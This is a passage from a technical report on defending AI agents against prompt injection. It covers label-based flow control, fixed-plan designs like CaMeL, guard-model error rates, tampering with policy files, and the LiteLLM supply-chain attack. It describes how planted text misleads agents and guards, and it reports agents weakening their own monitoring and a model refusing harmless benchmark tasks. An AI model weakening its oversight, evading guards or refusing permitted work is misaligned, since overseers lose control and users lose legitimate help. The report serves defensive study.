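Whether FIDES blocks the message to the courier depends on how the firm combines the two rules. If every email has to satisfy the confidentiality rule, FIDES blocks the contract's terms because the courier is not a permitted reader. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser setting for tools that send data out, in which a call needs to satisfy only one of the rules. This setting treats a disclosure as intentional if the agent decided on it using trusted information alone. It lets people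 share confidential material on purpose, but it would also let an agent with a careless plan send the terms to the courier.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without label checks carried out 152 of the planted attacks, and FIDES with checks carried out none. The ordinary agent also had no successful attacks once the researchers added label checks, so the checks were enough for security. The variables mattered because they let the agent complete more work under those checks in three of the four settings:

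| Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Travel was the exception because many of its tasks use tools that the policy allows even in an untrusted context. The ordinary agent could use them freely, while GPT-4o often handled FIDES's variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

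The perfect security result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it, but a firm must label its data without knowing where an attack will arrive. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a request, the layer will treat that text as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES also treats data with a missing label as trusted, the opposite of a fail-safe default.

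Labels also do little to stop misleading text that triggers no forbidden action. If the agent asks the isolated model for a covering note, text planted in the contract can make the note false or empty. FIDES still sends it, because the recipient and the decision to send are both legitimate. The firm could require the note itself to be trusted, but then the agent could not send counsel a summary of any outside document. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only altered text as successes, so the zero in their results covers only forbidden actions.

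Later designs try to reduce how much labels interfere with an agent's work. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, adds information about the labels and rules to the planner's instructions so that it can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions overall. Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison with undefended agents is unfair because it doesn't count human interruptions, when in practice many such agents ask a person before any consequential action.

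*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks the origin of each argument instead of one label for the whole conversation. For example, a rule could require the contract's identifier to come from the client's folder listing, whatever else the agent has read. When a necessary fact comes only from untrusted sources, *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) would accept the value if enough sources under separate control agree on it. It would not count copies of one false statement as extra support.

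Labels of this kind do not stop indirect leaks, in which an observer infers something confidential from the pattern of an agent's permitted actions.

### A plan fixed before the data arrives

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, keeps untrusted text out of planning entirely. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. A privileged model reads the user's trusted request and writes the entire plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the plan needs something from an untrusted document, such as a name or a summary, a quarantined model without tools extracts it. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and before each tool call it checks those records against the firm's policies.

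FIDES lets its planner choose the next step as it goes along. The planner can also read an untrusted variable, but FIDES then restricts what it can do. CaMeL's planner must write the whole plan before any results arrive. The plan may contain branches, such as "if the folder holds no signed contract, tell the employee". Data from a document can determine which branch the plan follows, but it cannot add a new one.

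For the firm, the plan would find the contract, email it to counsel, and send the courier a collection request with fixed wording. Planted text cannot add an email to a stranger, because the plan has no such step. The contract's terms can reach the courier only if the plan puts them in the message, and a policy on who may read the contract can still block that call.

A fixed plan does not guarantee that the values in it are right. Suppose the employee says, "Send the contract to the address in counsel's latest email." The quarantined model has to extract the address from untrusted text, and whoever wrote that text can influence where the contract goes. To prevent this, CaMeL needs an explicit policy, such as a rule that the recipient's address must come from a trusted source.

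CaMeLoT adds a check on the whole plan before anything runs. It converts the program into a map of every path that execution could take and tests whether any path breaks a rule. It would reject the plan above for taking a recipient from an untrusted source, then describe the fault to the planner, which can try again. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a particular step. CaMeL's ordinary checks would catch a missing approval only when execution reached that step, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT simplifies loops in the map, so it may also reject some safe plans.

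In 2025, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with more recent models in systems where one agent assigns work to others. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% when each agent used it separately. The remaining attacks succeeded because text that one agent treated as untrusted became part of its instructions to the next. When the researchers made the agents pass instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded.

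The results for individual models show how dated the 2025 figures are. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks. AgentDojo's standard attacks can no longer show much about what CaMeL adds to a model that already resists them. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the benchmark itself resembles an attack.

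Fixed plans still reduce task completion, though by less with better models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Separate channels reduced completion for those two models by less than one further point. Most failures occurred because the agent discovered that it needed another action only after the plan was complete. In others, a tool returned data for the wrong period or machine, and the program continued anyway.

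### When outside text has to direct the work

Some tasks require the agent to follow text that it has no reason to trust. For example, an employee may say, "Do whatever counsel asks for in this morning's email." The email then contains the instructions the agent needs, but it may also contain planted ones. The agent will fail at the task if a defence blocks all instructions in outside text, and it will be unprotected if the defence allows them all.

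Such tasks are rare in AgentDojo, which makes fixed plans look better than they may be in practice. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. Costa and colleagues' classification implies about 20, because they count any task whose correct actions or answer depend on what the tools return. CaMeL completed none of the six open-ended tasks that *DRIFT* (2025) identifies, while DRIFT, which can revise its plan as it works, completed 17.8%.

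Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require the agent to revise its plan. The agent also has to follow helpful instructions from third parties, such as a notice on a checkout page that asks it to log in first. The average task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. CaMeL and DRIFT lost much of their usefulness because they rely on an initial plan. Progent also became less useful because accurate rules are harder to write when the agent has more tools. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues recorded zero for CaMeL on every measure, with no completed tasks and no successful attacks. CaMeL needs extensive policies for each new set of tools, so poor configuration could account for some of that result.

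A planner can try to anticipate more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost anything may appear next. The adapted system's plans contain 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. This works only for situations the planner can foresee, which may not include an email with new instructions.

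Sapien handles delegation more directly. If an employee asks the agent to complete the items on a particular to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it only after the agent has fetched that list. No other document can add permissions, but anyone who can edit the list can influence what the agent may do. Progent would treat the new permissions as an expansion and ask for approval, and Prudentia can ask the employee to vouch for the list before the agent reads it. For open-ended work, the firm therefore still has to decide whose text may direct the agent. A fixed plan offers stronger protection for a task like sending counsel the contract, where the employee's request already specifies the recipient and the steps.

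## Guard models that misjudge, stall or fail

Rules about recipients, sequences and labels cannot detect what a sentence reveals. Suppose the firm forbids its agent to disclose anything that identifies another client. Code can search the covering note for names on the client list, but it will miss "the bottling company whose warehouse burned down in March", which any local lawyer would recognise. Organisations use guard models to enforce such policies.

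### How a guard model reaches a verdict

A guard model receives the text of a policy, a proposed action and some context, and returns a verdict. Google Cloud offers one called semantic governance policies. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that the product was in preview.

An administrator writes the rules in plain English. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts it and sends it to a policy engine. The engine also receives the rules, the user's request, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. A language model in the engine checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If the call fails either check, the engine replaces it with a denial and a reason.

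In one of Google's examples, a finance team's agent is allowed to email unreleased results only to company addresses. The engine lets through an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. In another, a planning document contains hidden instructions for the agent to delete some drafts. The engine blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

Google Cloud advises administrators to write exact limits in the tool's own terms, because the model handles "$50" better than "too expensive". But a deterministic check could enforce most of Google's sample rules, such as a cap on refunds or a list of permitted regions. Google argues that writing rules in plain English lets compliance staff change them without redeploying software. A guard model adds more when a rule depends on meaning, as with the covering note.

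### Wrong verdicts

A guard can be wrong. Google warns that the guard's verdicts may vary and recommends starting with a dry run, in which the engine logs verdicts without blocking anything.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives error rates for a guard in use. Claude Code is a programming agent, and in auto mode a guard model replaces the person who would otherwise approve its riskier actions. The guard's first stage gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and a second stage reasons at length about whatever the first flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%.

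The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of them, and the full guard missed 17%. With so few cases, the full guard's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the guard blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands in a larger test in August 2026.

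In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Google's documentation presents a similar weakness as correct behaviour. In its example, a rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval, but the engine allows one because the user writes in the chat that a manager approved it. A deterministic check could look for the approval in a record that the user cannot edit.

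Asking a guard model narrower questions may help. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) replaces one broad judgement with questions about single properties of an action, and a policy engine combines the answers. According to its title, this improves detection and reduces false alarms. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests a guard for conversational agents, has less favourable results. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the guard missed 1 of 19 violations when it had a checklist and 8 of 25 when it didn't. But it blocked 55% of compliant calls with the checklist, compared with 34% without it.

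### Guards influenced by what they judge

A guard model has the same weakness as the agent it checks, because it too receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Narisetty and colleagues cite evidence that planted text can influence guard models and that attackers who adapt to a detector often get past it.

Irrelevant features of a text can also affect a verdict. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Google's guidance that models used to grade AI outputs may favour longer answers and give too much weight to grammar or formatting. Those models grade finished work rather than control actions, but a guard that reads free text could have similar biases.

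The main defence is to withhold from the guard any text that an attacker or the agent could have written. Anthropic's guard receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might include a claim that the user had already approved an action, or tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. If instructions on a web page lead the agent to send a password to a stranger, the guard can still flag the tool call without having read the page.

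This leaves the guard with less evidence. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the guard cannot check whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up. Still, Anthropic found that the guard performed worse on cases of overreach when it also received the agent's explanations and the tool results. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

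When one agent assigns work to another, the second agent's guard sees the instructions as if they were a user's request. Anthropic therefore checks the assignment before handing it over, while a guard can still compare it with what the user said.

For business actions, the layer can replace free text with structured fields. The firm's guard could receive the recipient, the document's identifier and the client it belongs to, all from the firm's own records. The covering note is an exception, because checking whether it identifies another client requires reading it. The firm can give that check to an isolated model like the one in FIDES, limited to yes-or-no answers.

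In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, planted instructions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when the model had full access, and in 5.83% when OpenAI's reviewing model checked its actions. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test shows little about how much Anthropic's guard helps.

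### Training a guard on new cases

Developers can also train a guard on the kinds of violation it misses. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, an October paper from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, built a system that generates such cases. It starts from ten families of policy, including spending limits, forbidden hours and dual approval, and fits them to simulated business software. A call violates a policy if at least one of these holds:

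- the tool is not on the permitted list
- the call's arguments or the state of the system fail a condition that applies to the call
- the call reaches a resource outside the permitted set

Every violation in the tests uses a permitted tool, so a guard cannot succeed by recognising tool names.

Training took ten rounds. In each round, an attacking model drew on an archive of strategies to write requests, some of them designed to cause violations. A second model, which had not received the policy, turned the requests into tool calls. The calls ran in a sandbox, and a rule checker confirmed which ones broke the policy. The guard, built on the open model Qwen3-14B, then trained on equal numbers of violating and compliant calls. Strategies that produced new misses joined the archive for the next round.

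In use, the guard receives only the information available before an action, which consists of the user's request, the proposed call, the policy, the visible state and the tool's description. The researchers tested it on 1,070 cases from groups of simulated systems that also appeared in training and 304 cases from new groups. Half the cases in each set were violations.

| System | Violations let through, familiar / new groups (%) | Compliant cases blocked, familiar / new groups (%) |
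|---|---|---|
| No guard; agent has the policy in its instructions | 14.77 / 13.16 | 8.79 / 9.21 |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a small specialised guard | 32.52 / 28.29 | 2.80 / 0.66 |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.64 / 13.82 | 15.14 / 19.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.47 / 14.47 | 5.23 / 6.58 |
| Clef-Flash, a model built for such decisions | 13.46 / 10.53 | 12.15 / 13.16 |
| Phi-4 | 14.95 / 17.11 | 28.41 / 31.58 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 19.63 / 17.11 | 3.55 / 1.97 |
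| Qwen3-14B after training | 8.22 / 7.89 | 7.48 / 5.92 |

The trained guard let through 40 to 44% fewer violations than an agent with the policy in its instructions, and blocked fewer compliant cases. Its advantage over other guards is less clear. On the familiar groups, Claude Haiku 4.5 let through 2.25 points more violations than the trained guard but blocked 2.25 points fewer compliant cases. Training also made the guard stricter. It roughly doubled the share of compliant cases the guard blocked in the familiar groups and tripled it in the new ones.

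Updating the archive mostly taught the guard to block violations that a guard trained with a fixed archive had already flagged with "verify" or "modify". When only outright blocks counted, the fixed-archive guard let through 10.84% of violations in the familiar groups, compared with 8.22% for the guard trained with updates. The advantage disappeared when the researchers counted "verify" and "modify" as blocks too.

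A more basic limitation of the benchmark is that Shang and colleagues kept only test cases that the rule checker could decide, so code could have enforced every policy in the test. They acknowledge that they did not compare the guard with complete rule checks. The results are useful to a firm that has written policies but hasn't turned them into code. They provide little evidence of how well the guard enforces policies that are hard to express in code, such as the rule about identifying clients.

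New cases can also improve a guard without retraining. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded against auto mode. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the guard more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Among attacks Anthropic had not received, the guard then caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

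### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate guard produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the firm's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are malicious. The guard catches 95% of the malicious actions and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

- real alerts: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- false alarms: 0.02 × 99,990 ≈ 2,000
- share of alerts that are real: 9.5 / (9.5 + 2,000) ≈ 0.5%

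Fewer than 1 alert in 200 is real. Catching all 10 attacks would hardly change this, because the false alarms come from the 99,990 other actions. For half of the alerts to be real, the guard could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless actions. At the rates in Anthropic's March tests (0.4% false alarms and 17% misses), about 1 alert in 49 would be real.

The consequences of false alarms depend on what happens after an alert. If a person spends a minute reviewing each one, 2,000 false alarms a day take 33 hours to review, and overloaded reviewers become careless. OpenAI, writing about its automated code reviewer, warns that people will bypass a defence that is slow or noisy.

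A false alarm does less harm if the agent can try another way after the guard blocks an action. OpenAI found that its programming agent, Codex, reached an acceptable solution after more than half of denials in internal use. Retries also give a compromised agent more chances to get past the guard, so Anthropic's guard returns control to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, the program stops.

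### Guards that are too slow or too costly

An attacker may be able to defeat the guard by keeping it from answering, without deceiving it. Each verdict takes time and computing power. In Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a sample log entry for one refund records 1,859 tokens, nearly all of them input. At that rate, 100,000 actions a day would use about 186 million tokens. Longer conversations and more tool calls increase the load, whether an attacker or an agent stuck in a loop causes them.

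The firm has to decide in advance whether the layer fails open or closed for each kind of action when the guard is overloaded. Otherwise, staff under pressure to restore service may switch the check off. If the deterministic rules already allow a file to be read, the read could go ahead with a note in the log, provided the session's limits still apply. An email to an outsider should wait, because nobody can take it back.

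Google's sample configuration fails closed. That setting helps only with requests the gateway sends to the engine, so the firm's configuration must cover every model its agents call. The engine also cannot evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, and Google tells customers to turn streaming off.

Codex also fails closed, according to *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), a practitioner's blog post. OpenAI reports timeouts to the agent separately from denials and reminds it that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. An agent that confused the two might abandon legitimate work.

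Running deterministic checks first reduces the load on the guard. Claude Code uses fixed rules to let the agent read files and edit those inside the project, and sends riskier actions to the guard. It suspends any user rule so broad that it would let arbitrary code skip the guard. The two-stage design reduces the load further, because the guard reasons at length only about actions that its first stage flags.

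Limits on time and spending should apply to each user and session, so that a runaway agent uses up only its own allowance. Limits on input length make costs predictable, but they can remove information the guard needs. For example, Google's engine cuts off a tool's description at 750 characters, so an important condition after that point never reaches the model.

### Whether a gate may be a model

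Narisetty and colleagues conclude from their review of recent defences that "the gate must not be a model". The text that misleads an agent may also mislead its guard, and the guard's verdicts can vary. Nobody can analyse a language model completely, so it fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to verify. A low error rate doesn't solve this problem, because an attacker will look for the errors.

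Google, however, argues that some policies are "too complex to hard-code". Shang and colleagues add that code can enforce a rule only after somebody has encoded it, and only if the necessary information is available before the action. Code also works poorly with very general tools. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses formally verified rules, stops any call whose effect it cannot model. In one benchmark, 13% of the calls it stopped were of this kind, including general shell commands, which programming agents depend on.

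Much of the disagreement is about what the guard's approval can do. If an action must satisfy both the rules and the guard, a deceived guard cannot permit anything the rules forbid, though it can still block legitimate work. Google describes its product this way, as an addition to access controls that never overrides them.

Claude Code's guard has more power, because its approval lets actions run that would otherwise wait for a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The legal firm can use a guard to read covering notes, while code decides who may receive them. It can also require a staff member to approve any confidential contract, whatever the guard's verdict.

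## Tampering with the rules, settings and software of the layer

When code decides who can receive the firm's emails, it uses a list that somebody wrote. If a stranger's address is on the list, the enforcement point lets the contract go to the stranger and records the action as compliant. Complete mediation doesn't prevent this, because the check ran and applied the policy correctly.

A layer can come to enforce the wrong thing in four ways:

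- No effective policy. The firm installed the layer but never loaded its rules, so every email passes.
- A valid policy that permits too much. A rule meant for counsel's address covers everyone who uses the same email provider.
- An altered policy. Someone without the right to change the list adds an address to it.
- Compromised enforcement software. The list is correct, but the program that applies it contains an attacker's code.

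### A layer that enforces nothing

The threat model for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit lists four configurations in which agents can run without effective governance. Periculo, an outside red team (a group that attacks a system to look for weaknesses), found these configurations.

| Weakness | Effect | Microsoft's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No policy files loaded | The default is to allow, so every action passes | Always load policy files, and use strict mode, which denies whatever no rule allows |
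| Permissive mode in production | The layer allows all actions by default | Keep permissive mode for development and testing |
| Tool aliasing: a tool registered under an unexpected name | Rules that name the tool don't match it | Strict mode, and patterns instead of exact names |
| Governance code imported but not configured | The system counts as "governed" with no rules in force | Two commands, `agt doctor` and `agt audit`, that check what the layer actually enforces |

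The last weakness also misleads the people who should notice the others. In Microsoft's example, a developer adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets the policy files, and the dashboard still shows the agent as governed. Microsoft planned a start-up warning and a dashboard that shows what is actually enforced. Both Microsoft documents predate version 4 of the toolkit, and Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's assessment, lists releases up to 4.1.0. A firm should therefore check the defaults in the version it installs.

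Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from May, requires the engine to deny an action if it cannot read a policy file or hits an error while evaluating a rule, but to allow the action if no policy has been loaded. A typing error in the policy file therefore stops the agent's work and draws complaints, while a deployment that leaves the file out runs normally, with no checks.

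A start-up test is a better safeguard than a warning. Before the agent does any work, the firm's software attempts an action that the policy must refuse, such as sending an email to a test address that is not on any list. The agent starts only if the layer blocks the email and logs the refusal. Toyoda and colleagues began every run of their coverage experiment this way. Unlike inspecting the settings, the test exercises the rules, the enforcement point and the log together. Each test covers only one rule on one path, so the firm needs a separate test for each serious prohibition and should repeat all the tests after every policy change.

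### Deny by default, and rules keyed to names

Deny by default applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to an agent's actions. It makes mistakes easier to notice and protects the firm when a prohibition silently fails to apply.

In Microsoft's draft, a condition that refers to missing information counts as false. Suppose a rule blocks any email whose "recipient" is outside an approved list, but one mail tool names that field "to". The condition is then false, so the rule doesn't match and the default applies. When the engine consults an outside policy engine and gets an error, it tries the next one and applies the default if none gives an answer. Either fault lets the email out if the default is "allow" and blocks it if the default is "deny".

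One setting in the draft doesn't follow this logic. An empty list of permitted tools permits every tool, so an administrator who deletes the last entry to shut an agent down would instead give it access to every tool. Under the draft, administrators disable tools by setting the number of permitted calls to zero.

Rules that identify tools by name are fragile because whoever registers a tool chooses its name. A rule against `send_email` doesn't cover the same program registered as `mail_client`. Patterns cover more names, but only those the rule's author thought of. A list of permitted names blocks any name not on it, though a different program could still be registered under a permitted name.

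Microsoft's draft recommends an optional check of a tool's content using a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. In strict mode, the layer blocks any tool without a registered fingerprint. Outside strict mode, it allows them with a warning. Somebody has to register a new fingerprint after each update, and the firm cannot compute one for code on a supplier's server. The fingerprint also doesn't depend on how the agent uses a general tool, so a command shell has the same one whether it lists files or uploads them.

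The sturdier approach is to write rules about effects. *LEANGUARD* (November 2026) requires a reviewed description of every tool's arguments and what the tool reads or changes. The layer permits a call only if the agent has a grant for each effect, so an attacker gains nothing by renaming a tool. Writing the descriptions takes a lot of work, and the researchers needed them for 199 tools to run one benchmark.

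### Valid rules that permit too much

Blocking every action that no rule allows leads to complaints, and the quickest way to resolve a complaint is to broaden a rule. Automatic checks may not catch a rule that is too broad. Microsoft supplies a check that runs before a developer commits a change to a policy file. It looks for required fields, valid operators and correct structure, so a rule that lets the agent email anyone can pass.

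A firm can learn more by comparing the new policy with the old one. Microsoft's draft requires software to be able to list the differences between two versions field by field, and it defines when one policy is "stricter" than another. That definition is a poor basis for approving changes because it counts the blocked patterns without comparing them and leaves out the list of permitted tools. A policy could qualify as stricter after somebody replaced an important pattern with a trivial one and lowered an unrelated limit. Progent's comparison is much better for this purpose because it determines whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not.

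Rules from several authors can also combine badly. Under the draft's default setting, the matching rule with the highest priority wins, whether it allows or denies, so a reviewer has to know the priority of every other rule to predict what a new one will do. The draft also offers a setting in which any denial wins, which it describes as the safest. A firm where the security team and the lawyers both write rules should probably use that setting, because a careless permission from one group then cannot override the other group's prohibition.

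### Who may change the rules

A digital signature lets the layer detect an altered policy. The person who approves the policy signs its fingerprint with a private key, and the layer, which holds only the matching public key, rejects any file whose signature is invalid. If an administrator without the signing key adds an address to the list of recipients, the layer rejects the edited file. The administrator could still restore last year's list, which has a valid signature and may include a lawyer the firm has since dismissed. The signed file therefore needs a version number, and the layer should reject any version older than the last one it accepted.

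A signature shows who approved a policy and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the approval was wise. Having one person write a change and another approve it applies Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege, provided the approver understands what the change does. Rubinlake points out that changing a policy in Microsoft's toolkit means editing a settings file, running tests and deploying the result, which leaves legal and compliance staff dependent on engineers. At the law firm, the partner who knows which counsel is on the case may not be able to read the file. She should get a list of the change's consequences, such as "the agent may now email this address", along with any past actions that would have had a different outcome under the new rules.

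Large organisations often have policies at several levels. In Microsoft's draft, a department's rule cannot override an organisation-wide denial of the same name, even if the department gives its rule a higher priority. But a department can use its policy file to opt out of inheriting the organisation's policies altogether, so the organisation has to control who writes policy files at every level.

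The governed agent's account should not have write access to the policy files, the layer's settings or the code that connects the agent to its monitor. ABC News reports that, according to OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure, agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring. An agent can do such damage without hostile intent, and telling it to leave the settings alone does not prevent it from changing them. This restriction is difficult to apply to programming agents, because the connecting code may be part of the software they maintain. The firm can put the monitor outside that software, at a gateway or in the kernel, or require a person to approve every change to the relevant files.

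The facts the layer bases its decisions on need the same protection as its rules. Microsoft's draft warns that if the component that gathers those facts runs in the same process as the agent, a compromised agent could alter them. An agent that can change its recorded identity or its count of past calls could get around the policy without changing it. For high-security uses, the draft recommends evaluating policy in a separate process or signing the facts.

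### What a proof adds

Even with the right policy and honest facts, the code that evaluates them may contain a mistake. The system in *LEANGUARD* addresses this with policies written in Lean. Each policy has permits, which authorise a class of actions, requirements, which must also hold, and forbids, which block an action outright. The layer's decision is:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no error occurred)

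For the firm, a permit might allow emails to counsel, a requirement might be that a staff member has confirmed the exact message, and a forbid might block attachments from another client's folder. The layer denies any call that has no permit. Rules can also depend on earlier events. For example, a rule might let the agent change a record only after looking it up. If information is missing, the layer here treats this as an error and denies the call, whereas in Microsoft's draft missing information makes a condition false.

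The researchers write a separate definition of what such a policy means, using a logic for statements about the order of events. They then prove that the program allows an action exactly when that definition does, for every possible history and not just the sample that testing could cover. Lean checks the proofs once, when somebody builds the policy, so they don't slow down individual decisions.

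The proof takes the Lean policy as given, so it cannot show that the policy matches what the organisation wanted. For τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the researchers translated written policies for a shop, an airline and a telecom company into 45 rules, with a language model drafting the translation and people correcting it. They translated only the requirements that a check on tool calls can enforce. Two of the rules came out stricter than the originals, and these account for 164 of the 1,702 calls the system stopped. The guarantee also assumes that the layer receives accurate data about the state of the records, that no call bypasses it, and that a recorded consent reflects what the customer agreed to.

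On τ²-bench, five Qwen models without the guard made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With the guard they made none, which follows from the design because the paper counts a call as forbidden if the Lean policy denies it. As a more independent measure, a language model judged the conversations against the written policies. It flagged 9.7% without the guard and 6.5% with it, when the guard explained its denials to the agent. An audit of the conversations still flagged with the guard found errors by the judge, but also requirements missing from the Lean policy and false records of consent.

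The agents completed 72.7% of these tasks without the guard and 70.9% with it, a difference that chance could explain. When the guard refused calls without an explanation, completion fell to 68.9%, a drop that chance probably doesn't explain.

A second benchmark, DTap, tests prompt injection. Direct attacks arrive in the user's own request, and indirect ones in material the agent reads.

| DTap result (%) | No guard | With the guard |
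|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9 | 5.9 |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3 | 3.8 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1 | 12.5 |

The last row makes the other two less convincing. The researchers let the agents read records but not change them, so the guard blocked most useful work along with the attacks. The telecom tasks provide fairer evidence because they rarely require changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the agents still completed about 75% of the harmless tasks. The experiment doesn't show how many attacks would succeed against an agent that needs to send emails and has permission to do so.

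Because the guard has to stop any call whose effect it cannot model, it would severely limit an agent that works mainly through a shell. The firm could replace the shell with narrower tools whose effects it can describe, or run the commands in a sandbox and accept that no proof covers what happens inside. The guard also cannot block harm in the agent's own words. In customer service and travel, attacks through the text of a reply succeeded in 30.2% of conversations with the guard and 41.0% of those without it.

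### The compromise of LiteLLM

All of these measures depend on the firm running the software it thinks it is running. In March 2026, users of LiteLLM had reason to doubt that they were. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives developers access to hundreds of language models. It sits between an application and the models it calls, rather than between the harness and its tools.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that on 24 March an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of the software to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, bypassing the project's release process. The added code searched the machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to a lookalike domain that LiteLLM didn't own. The public source code was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

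The attacker probably got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain that the company's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. They believe a compromised copy ran during a scan and could read the credentials for publishing releases. Those credentials were permanent, and the scanner had access to secrets it did not need because every step of the build ran in the same environment.

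Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. The maintainers say about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the upload at 10:39. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the package before 16:00. The difference matters because heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security company Snyk's estimate of around 3.4 million downloads a day. At an even rate, that is about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 420,000 in three hours. Both figures include downloads of older, clean versions, so neither is an estimate of the number of victims.

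Whether users were affected depended mostly on whether they had pinned the version, which means naming the exact release to install. Anyone who asked for the latest LiteLLM that morning, or installed another package that depended on it, could get the malicious code. LiteLLM's official container image pins its dependencies and was unaffected. Pinning delays security fixes as well as attacks, so somebody has to review and adopt new releases. Dholakia and Jaff plan a waiting period before LiteLLM adopts new versions of other people's packages. A one-day wait would have been enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM releases. Pinning is easy to neglect even in governance software. Microsoft's sample configuration for its policy-file checks fetches the checks from the project's constantly changing main branch, with a comment advising users to pin a release instead.

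LiteLLM now signs its container images, so users can verify that an image came from the maintainers. The March attack did not come through those images. For Python packages, the maintainers are moving to short-lived publishing credentials, which would be of little use a day after being stolen. They are also separating tests, security scans and publishing into isolated environments.

The incident shows a risk of keeping credentials in the gateway rather than the agent, since anyone who compromises the gateway gets all of them at once. The arrangement is still sensible, because the agent reads strangers' text all day, while the gateway's code changes only when somebody updates it. But the firm should apply the same network restrictions to the gateway as to the agent. A list of permitted destinations would have blocked the transmission to the false LiteLLM domain, even with the malicious code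 already running.

### Re-running decisions

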